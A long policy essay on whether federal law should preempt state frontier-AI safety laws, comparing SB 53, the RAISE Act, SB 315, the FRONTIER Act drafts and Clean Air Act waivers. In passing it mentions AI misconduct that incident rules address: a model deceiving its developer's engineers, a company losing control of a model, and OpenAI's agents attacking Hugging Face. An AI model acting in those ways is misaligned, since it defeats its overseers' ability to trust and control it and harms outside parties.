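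The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. A president can use one to direct the attorney general to sue California, but not to excuse a developer from obeying SB 53, which took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed his order. Trump also asked for legislation, which suggests that he needed Congress to override state laws.

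The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is right about presidents, but agencies can preempt state law where Congress has given them the power. The FCC would have to find that power in communications statutes that Congress did not write with AI models in mind.

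The funding conditions face a similar limit. Congress created the broadband programme without any condition about AI, and the Supreme Court expects conditions on federal grants to states to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The order seems to have been drafted with this objection in mind. It requires the Commerce Department to describe how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband networks, and it denies money to states only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The proposed link is that faster networks make AI applications possible, but this link is weak for SB 53 because a developer's safety plan has very little to do with rural broadband access.

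### What the order achieved

The threat to cut broadband funding had produced no cuts by September 2026, because the department had not issued the rules for spending the money. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that roughly $21 billion remained in the programme after the first round of state proposals. Early that month, officials invited new proposals for building networks and left other uses for later. Senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on those other uses on 30 September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Republicans from rural states also wanted the money, which made it politically awkward to withhold.

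The administration's best-known success in court was against the Colorado AI Act, which, unlike SB 53, required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity.

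Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement. Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), counted this as the task force's first win. But no judge had decided whether the law was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. Colorado's governor had also invited legislators to revise the law when he signed it in 2024, and LexBlog notes that they began trying to do so before Trump's order.

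On 14 May, Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement for the Colorado AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they still passed a state AI law based on disclosure.

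In August, the Justice Department filed a statement in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

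The FTC's proposed statement also has little bearing on frontier laws, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't require developers to change a model's answers. Under the FTC's theory, a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly steers a model's answers away from what they would expect, even to comply with a state law. Steptoe, a law firm, calls this a significant new theory under the FTC Act and says the statement also makes a conflict-preemption argument against state AI laws. Suppose a state required a recruitment model to adjust its rankings of candidates. The FTC might call the adjusted rankings deceptive if the employer expected unadjusted ones. EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes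 the policy as aimed at undisclosed objectives, so a company could also avoid much of the problem by telling the employer about the adjustment.

In February 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department to consider New York's RAISE Act and the Colorado law as it prepared its list (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act's final amendments the next month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

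Other states may have been more cautious. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 by mid-2025, and suggested that federal pressure might explain some of the fall. Some of it is due to scheduling, because four state legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

In March, the administration turned back to Congress, recommending a law to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Jung thought this was the right approach because lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and the challenger must prove each law invalid. Democrats instead proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's order.

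### The argument against a patchwork

One argument for blocking state AI laws is that complying with them is expensive. A company that sells one product nationwide has to read, interpret and follow every state's law, and it pays lawyers for this even where the laws are compatible. Large companies can absorb the expense more easily than their smaller rivals, so the laws may protect the firms they were meant to restrain. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said in Fortune (2025), "AI doesn't understand state borders." The United States became rich partly because a company in one state could sell to the other 49 without facing new rules at each border.

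Supporters of preemption add that American developers are competing with Chinese ones. If several states each delayed a model by a few weeks, the combined delay could erase a meaningful share of America's lead, because Chinese developers would not have to wait.

The best part of the argument is that Congress represents every state, so it is the natural place to settle a question that affects more than one. A state can limit a rule about hiring software to jobs within its borders, but a developer can't sensibly train one model for California and another for Ohio. If California required changes to how companies train models, people in Ohio would use the changed model without having voted for anyone who wrote the rule.

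How well this case applies to the frontier laws depends on which laws one counts. The Washington Examiner cited about 1,000 AI bills that state and local governments had enacted or were considering in spring 2025, before any of the three frontier laws was enacted. PolitiFact found that most enacted state AI laws dealt with matters such as health care, government use, crime, employment and elections. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found only 26 laws enacted in 2025 with broad requirements for private companies. For frontier models, CSIS names the California, New York and Illinois laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Blocking these three laws would not relieve a frontier developer of the many other state laws it may well have to deal with.

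Nobody in this dispute has offered a good measurement of what the frontier laws cost. Trump's order says a patchwork makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", but gives no figure, and start-ups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the main duties of all three laws. A hypothetical compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company at that threshold and a far smaller share from OpenAI or Google.

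The argument about competition with China is also weak against these laws, because none of them requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, so a Chinese competitor should learn little of use. The argument would be much stronger against New York's abandoned ban on releasing dangerous models, which could have kept a product off the market.

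The concern that one state would govern the rest still holds despite these objections. Frontier laws are few and probably cheap to comply with, but they regulate a product that is the same everywhere. Disclosure laws raise less of a problem, since Ohioans can read a framework published for Californians and lose nothing by it. A state that also required design changes would be imposing its choices on Ohioans to a much greater degree.

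### Whether a state disclosure law burdens interstate commerce

In his order, Trump also accused some states of unlawfully regulating beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly targets protectionism, such as a tax only on goods from other states.

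The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere had to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

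All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that rule. They split over a second argument, based on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court said a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' case. Some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden, and others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. But six justices would have kept the balancing test, so a company can still use it to challenge a state AI law.

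SB 53 should survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge fairly comfortably. It would be hard to call the law protectionist, because it treats developers alike wherever they are based and several of the largest are in California. After *Ross*, a developer can't win just by showing that it follows California's rules nationwide. Under the balancing test, a court would weigh the cost of writing and publishing documents against the benefit of warning Californians about catastrophic risks. The pork producers in *Ross* estimated that California's rule would raise their production costs by about 9%, and they still lost. A developer would struggle to show a similar increase from a disclosure duty. Illinois's audits cost more, but they also give the state a benefit that disclosure alone does not.

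The result could change if state laws began to contradict each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers would have had to change mudguards on the way from one state to the other. Two states that required incompatible safety training for the same model would create much the same problem, but different deadlines for incident reports do not.

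SB 53 is legally weaker when applied to developers with no connection to California, because courts remain suspicious of laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state. New York's law mostly avoids this problem by covering only models with a link to the state. The difference may never matter, because the large developers all offer their models in California.

The First Amendment may be a bigger threat to disclosure laws than the Commerce Clause. Courts usually let states require companies to publish plain facts about their products, but are less willing to let states make companies express opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk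 is also an opinion. California could reply that a company's own tests and safety procedures are facts about what it sells. California's comparison seems to fit most of SB 53's requirements better.

### A ceiling of zero

If the federal government blocks state laws without adding any duty of its own, it sets a ceiling of zero. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have prevented states from enforcing a duty to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident, and no federal law would have required either. Companies that published frameworks would have done so voluntarily and could have stopped at any time.

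Supporters of preemption object that "zero" is an exaggeration, because ordinary law would still apply. Evans and Langworthy wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. They are largely right about fraud and defective products. But a negligence suit usually begins after somebody has been hurt, which makes it much less useful for catastrophic risks. It also doesn't require a developer to tell the state within 72 hours that a model has deceived the developer's own engineers.

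A moratorium would remove one of the main reasons for developers to accept a federal law, although it might also be defended as a way to give Congress time. While states can regulate, a company that dislikes their rules may agree to federal duties in exchange for uniformity. Once Congress has blocked the states for ten years, the company already has uniformity and can oppose any federal duty without giving it up. The sequence therefore matters. Blackburn wanted federal protections before preemption, whereas Trump's order told officials to challenge state laws while the national standard was still only a plan.

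Blocking state AI laws without replacing them makes sense to someone who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are too speculative to regulate, since on that view the state laws cost money and achieve nothing. Anyone who wants a single national safety standard would find a moratorium much harder to defend, because it would remove the only safety duties in force and reduce the pressure on Congress to write new ones.

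## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: a federal ceiling or a federal floor

The moratorium would have freed developers from state AI laws without giving them any federal duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but also to put the largest developers under federal safety rules. They published the plan as a 269-page discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced a 74-page bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with two co-sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

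The draft and the bill would each set a federal ceiling, but the ceilings would differ in how much state law they cover and how long they last.

### The June draft: a three-year ceiling on developing models

The June draft would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happens once a model is available for use. The draft also preserved generally applicable laws and common-law claims, such as negligence suits. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

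Most of the federal duties offered in exchange came from the state laws. Companies with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California. Whistleblower protection would have covered contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which California and Illinois require.

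The main addition was a system of licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. Twice a year, one of them would have checked whether a large developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's auditors check only whether the developer is following its framework. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, the auditors would have been immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. The text's only exception was for deaths and serious injuries caused by an auditor's willful misconduct.

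The framework and audit duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had then done nothing, developers would have lost their protection from state law on the same day their main federal duties ended, and states could presumably have started enforcing their own laws again.

Accounts of the draft disagree about whether it would displace the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among several state laws that the draft would not override. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and separately lists other California laws that it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing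 and preempting state laws. The draft's section on "federalization" contains only a ban on state laws about development, with no exception for the three frontier laws.

The Examiner was therefore wrong about SB 315, but right about the laws it also mentioned on deepfakes and AI in advertising. "Federalize" was a euphemism for preempting a state law and replacing it with a similar federal one.

Even so, the draft would not have displaced the three laws entirely, because some of their duties concern models already on the market. If a company lost control of a model a month after releasing it, New York could have argued that its reporting rule governed an event after deployment. The company could have answered that the rule was part of a law about developing frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes like this because many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

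### The July bill: a narrower ceiling with no end date

Under the July bill, no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing related to catastrophic risk, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from harms involving AI, decide what AI systems their own agencies buy, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

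| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not regulate | Development of any AI model | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting by AI developers |
| How long the ceiling lasts | Three years | No end date |
| Developers with the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
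| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Check that a developer follows its framework | Licensed auditor, twice a year | Independent auditor, every year |
| Check that the safeguards are adequate | Licensed auditor, twice a year | Licensed assessor, at least every six months, for the very largest developers only |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

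The sponsors changed the bill's federal requirements as much as its preemption clause. They adopted the 72-hour reporting deadline used in New York and Illinois and widened the list of incidents that developers must report. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, a requirement that New York lost when Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a very thin one.

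The power to issue emergency orders goes beyond anything in the three state laws. After a preliminary finding that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order there. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who disobeyed willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

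The word "new" in the preemption clause could lead to a dispute over whether the clause covers existing state laws. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they took effect before the federal law, and that the clause only stops states from adding to them. Developers would reply that Congress had no reason to forbid states to "enforce" laws if it meant to leave existing ones alone. They could also cite the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Developers probably have the better argument about what the sponsors intended, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary. The June draft avoided the problem by forbidding states to "continue in effect" the laws it covered.

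The clause may also reach further than its sponsors intended. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to catastrophes or to frontier models. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the developer could claim that federal law had displaced the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation probably had this kind of case in mind when it warned, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that drafting problems could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

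On 19 November, Trahan proposed further revisions to the bill. They are hers alone and don't bind Obernolte or the other sponsors. A sponsor can't amend a bill already referred to committee just by announcing changes, so H.R. 9925 keeps its July wording unless the House or one of its committees votes to change it.

### What would happen to three state duties

The table applies the draft and the bill to Illinois's yearly audit, New York's 72-hour incident report and California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. It assumes that courts accept the sponsors' view that the July clause covers existing laws. The last column shows what would happen if Congress kept every federal duty in the July bill but turned the ceiling into a floor.

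| State duty | June draft | July bill | July bill's duties with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly audit | Unenforceable for work before release; federal audits twice a year instead | Unenforceable; a similar yearly federal audit instead | Survives beside the federal audit |
| New York: 72-hour report | Unenforceable for incidents before release, arguable for later ones; federal deadline of 15 days | Unenforceable; federal deadline of 72 hours | Survives beside the federal report |
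| California: training-data summary | Unenforceable, in the view of Trahan's office; no federal equivalent | Probably survives | Survives |

The July bill would replace Illinois's audit requirement with a federal one that keeps most of it. Much of the federal text matches Illinois's nearly word for word, including the ban on financial interests between auditor and developer and the question of whether the developer has "substantially complied". The federal audit would be slightly narrower, because the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. Illinois's auditor also checks whether the developer has met the statute's requirements on transparency reports and misleading statements.

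The July bill would keep New York's 72-hour deadline in substance, but the state would lose control of the reports. Developers would send them to the federal Under Secretary instead of the state's own office, and New York's attorney general could opt in to receive them. The opt-in clause sets no deadline for forwarding reports, so New York might learn of an incident well after 72 hours. The June draft would have been a clearer loss for the state because it replaced the 72-hour deadline with one five times as long.

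The training-data law shows how much the sponsors narrowed the ceiling. Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt AB 2013 because the law also burdens start-ups and open-source developers, and transparency rules should focus on frontier companies. The draft did not replace it with a federal requirement to summarize training data. The July clause covers disclosures about how a company trained a model only if they relate to catastrophic risk. A summary of the books, websites and personal data in a training set mostly concerns copyright and privacy, so California could probably keep requiring it.

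State whistleblower laws would probably survive the July bill as well, because the clause covers disclosures "by a developer", and an engineer's report to the attorney general is not a disclosure by a developer. That weakens Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, but only for people whom a state law protects.

### Gaps between the ceiling and the federal duties

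The July bill would stop states from regulating some companies that it would not fully regulate itself. Its ceiling protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever their size, but its framework and audit duties apply only above the spending and revenue thresholds. For example, a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development in the past three years would count as large in all three states and need a safety framework. The federal bill would not require one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and the states no longer could. Under the bill, the company would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about new models.

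The spending test would also cover companies that the state laws do not. A developer that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under any state law. Companies with no revenue, which were thought to include Safe Superintelligence, would not be covered by either the federal bill or the state laws.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The review would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd, because those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it, and no state could act in the meantime.

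Timing creates another gap. If Congress enacted the July text on 1 March 2027, the ceiling would apply that day and California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, but large developers would not owe a federal framework until 1 March 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late August 2027 to set up the system for receiving incident reports, so developers might have nowhere to send the 72-hour report for almost six months. They would still have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

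Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the market for private assessors will take years to develop while the ceiling takes effect at once. His complaint is fair for licensed assessors, because the bill sets no date for the first licence and gives the largest developers a year after it to hire one. But the ordinary compliance audit doesn't depend on a licence and would start within a year of enactment, only two months after Illinois's audits if the bill passed on the date above. The sponsors could close most of these gaps by delaying each part of the ceiling until the matching federal duty is in force.

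### Why "stronger" is hard to judge

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Applying this test means comparing laws that do different things. The July bill provides for emergency orders but not whistleblower protection, and California's SB 53 does the reverse. Someone who expects the main threat to come from a visibly dangerous model would prefer the federal bill, while someone more worried about companies hiding what they know might prefer California's law.

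Even the penalties are hard to rank by strictness. The federal bill allows up to $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million under the bill, but only $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as a single violation. A company that filed an incident report one day late for the second time could owe more under state law, up to $3 million in New York or Illinois compared with $1 million under the federal bill. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the same formula in the June draft might be less strict than the states' penalties, because state law does not clearly limit a developer to one penalty a day for a continuing violation.

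The state and federal proposals also call for different kinds of audit. Massachusetts's pending bill would have outside evaluators assess a company's models for catastrophic risk every four months. The federal assessors would only have to report every six months, but they would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would also need a licence, could demand unredacted records, and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

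A pure floor avoids most of this difficulty because nobody has to rank the laws. A developer obeys both the federal and state laws, and a judge is needed only if they really conflict. If Congress sets a ceiling with an exception for stronger state laws, the laws must be ranked, and legislators would have to define "stronger", as federal health privacy rules define "more stringent". People also have to rank the laws, at least roughly, to decide whether the FRONTIER Act is a good trade.

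### Who supports the trade

The sponsors say the trade benefits both sides. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan says the public gets independent oversight and developers get "a single, clear national standard." Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass. In August he was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

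President Trump had asked for a uniform federal standard, but not for the duties in the June draft. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as WLF recalls. Days before the draft appeared, he signed an executive order under which federal agencies would review new frontier models, but only if developers volunteered them. The draft's compulsory audits and emergency orders go well beyond voluntary review. The administration's position had nonetheless shifted. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes officials who dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then changed their tone after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

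Some of the strongest opposition came from groups that want AI regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up state protections "for nothing in return". She was right about the ceiling, but the draft did offer something in return, because it included audits of whether a company's safeguards were adequate, which no state required. Haworth also feared for child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. The draft protected general laws and rules on how people use AI, but it might well have preempted a child-safety law that required companies to train a chatbot differently.

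Carson called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" but was milder about the July bill, which he said had dealt with some of his group's critical concerns. Besides the timing, he objected that the ceiling no longer had an end date and that developers would still decide whether the benefits of a dangerous model justified releasing it. He is largely right about the release decision. A licensed assessor could report that a company's safeguards were inadequate and recommend changes, but the bill would not automatically keep the model off the market. The Secretary could intervene only if the risk was imminent, and so could not act against a model that was too dangerous to release but unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon.

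Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. The group endorsed the July bill after the sponsors limited the ceiling to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office is hardly a neutral source, but the group's change of position is evidence that the narrowing mattered. The July bill would still prevent states from requiring transparency or evaluation on catastrophic risk, the one subject that the frontier laws address.

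Opposition to the trade crossed party lines. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that a coalition of Massachusetts groups, including Common Cause and local chapters of Indivisible, urged Trahan to reconsider preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of two national unions gave the draft a "hard no". NetChoice, the trade group that had fought Illinois's audits, generally supported the June draft but said the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

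### Buzbee's case for keeping several regulators

William Buzbee's *Asymmetrical Regulation* contains the best general argument against a ceiling of this kind. Under a federal floor, state legislators, state agencies and courts hearing injury claims can keep working on the problem, and any of them can respond if the federal rule proves too weak. A ceiling leaves the decision to one institution, so its mistakes stay in place until that institution corrects them.

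Buzbee is concerned partly that a ceiling limits what lawmakers can learn. Regulators often set a standard before anyone understands a risk well, and the standard becomes outdated as the technology changes. States that try stricter rules produce evidence about whether those rules work. A ceiling stops these trials, so Congress has less evidence when it revisits its own law.

He also worries that a ceiling would give companies more reason to concentrate their lobbying on Congress, because a weak federal rule would prevent states from adopting stricter ones. Under a floor, companies that persuaded Congress to adopt a weak rule would still have to deal with the states.

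A mistake in the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could last. If the computing threshold became outdated, the Under Secretary could not lower it, and California could not apply a lower one of its own.

Trahan's office answered the worry about a single regulator by describing the June draft as one standard with many enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Under that draft, state attorneys general could opt in and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, and the July bill keeps this arrangement. This improves on the current situation, in which only three states have a frontier law to enforce.

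But having many enforcers doesn't fix a weak rule, and the U.S. attorney general could halt a state's case by suing over the same violation. The state's case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore block the state's case by suing the company and agreeing to a cheap, binding settlement.

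The quality of the rules would depend heavily on the Commerce Department, which had already missed its deadline for listing onerous state laws. Funding is also uncertain. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to license the auditors and has a current budget of $15 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the draft's rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

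Buzbee's argument has limits when applied to frontier AI. A floor lets states correct a federal rule that is too lenient but not one that is too strict, since they can't go below it. A state's stricter rules can also affect people elsewhere, who had no vote on them. A ceiling can also include ways to correct its own rules. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would review the rules for frameworks every year, and congressional auditors would report annually on whether the licensed assessors are independent of the industry. These provisions make the ceiling less rigid, but both rely on federal officials noticing a problem and wanting to fix it.

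### The bargaining reply

Buzbee's comparison is most persuasive if Congress can choose between a floor and a ceiling that impose the same duties. Supporters of accepting a ceiling in exchange for federal duties doubt that it can. They argue that companies and their allies in Congress accept audits and emergency orders because they get uniform rules in return. Without the ceiling, on this view, the duties would lose the votes they need, and the alternative to the FRONTIER Act would be no federal law.

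The votes in Congress give this argument some force. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so neither party can usually pass a major law alone. Andy Jung, writing for WLF, supports preemption but also thinks the administration can get it only through a bipartisan compromise. The moratorium, which offered nothing in exchange for preemption, failed in the Senate.

The bargain would also bring protections that the states have not provided, such as emergency orders and reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt. Attorneys general in every state could enforce the rules, including in the 47 states without a frontier law. Someone who expects dangerous models within two or three years might reasonably take these protections now and accept that states will have less freedom later.

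Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit requirement, although Illinois could not protect them from stricter laws elsewhere. Whatever their motives, their support shows that the claim that industry accepts duties only in exchange for uniformity is too strong. The claim fits trade groups such as NetChoice better than it fits these two developers.

The bargaining argument also explains why the ceiling's end date matters. A permanent ceiling would weaken developers' reasons to accept further federal duties, much as the moratorium would have done. The June draft kept pressure on developers by letting the ceiling lapse after three years. In July the sponsors narrowed the ceiling but made it permanent, which gave states freedom over many subjects and removed their future leverage on catastrophic risk.

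Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance as written. The July bill narrows the preemption, which resolves much of that objection. A version that combined July's narrow subject areas with June's three-year limit, and started each part of the ceiling only when its federal replacement was ready, would give each side most of what it wants. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but they would have a period of uniform rules and a reason to negotiate before it ended.

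### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, after the November elections. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so if H.R. 9925 has not passed by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so her own revisions may be a better guide to the next version than their joint bill. She would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

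Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a rival framework for frontier AI. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave it a mixed review in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), he argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry but "must be a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. On that view, a federal floor would defeat the purpose of a federal law, because developers would have to follow the federal rules as well as all the state ones.

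Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), Londoño expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats who want heavy regulation towards lighter rules.

The veto threat may be less useful to supporters of preemption than Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. If Trump vetoes a strict federal law, the state laws stay in force and other states can add to them, the outcome he has been trying to prevent since 2025. Democrats who prefer a floor can tolerate that result more easily than he can, so they have less reason to accept a weak federal law that sets a ceiling. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard.

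## Vehicle emissions: two permitted standards

Congress can also choose something between a floor and a ceiling. For pollution from new cars, it has let one state, California, exceed the federal rule since 1967, and let other states copy California since 1977. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards nationwide. The arrangement spread California's rules widely, but it made the state's power depend on federal permission, which the Bush administration refused in 2008 and the first Trump administration partly withdrew in 2019.

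### How the Clean Air Act limits the states

Section 209 of the Clean Air Act starts with a ceiling that bars states from setting or enforcing their own emission standards for new vehicles (U.S. Code, *State standards*). States also can't require a new car to pass their own emissions inspection before its first sale. They can still regulate vehicles already on the road, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), so they can restrict where heavy trucks drive.

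The same section lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ceiling. It limits waivers to states that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966. Only California had, though the statute doesn't name it.

California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA then holds a public hearing and must grant the waiver unless it finds one of these faults:

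- California's determination was arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the Act's requirements on technology and lead time for carmakers.

Once California has a waiver, a car that meets its standard also counts as meeting the federal one, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025) explains. A company can therefore build all its cars to California's standard and sell them in all 50 states.

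Section 177, which appears in the U.S. Code as *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, allows states other than California to adopt vehicle standards only if the standards are "identical" to California's and both states adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. The adopting state may not do anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle" different from both the federal and the Californian versions.

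Suppose the federal limit for some pollutant were 10 milligrams per mile and California had a waiver for a limit of 6. New York could keep the federal limit by doing nothing, or it could adopt California's. It could not choose 8, or 4, even if its air were dirtier than California's.

### Why Congress let one state go further

California began regulating vehicle emissions before the federal government did. Its legislature ordered vehicle pollution standards in 1959, and state officials developed the country's first set during the 1960s. When Congress preempted state standards in 1967, it protected carmakers from what the Congressional Research Service calls a "patchwork quilt" of state programmes.

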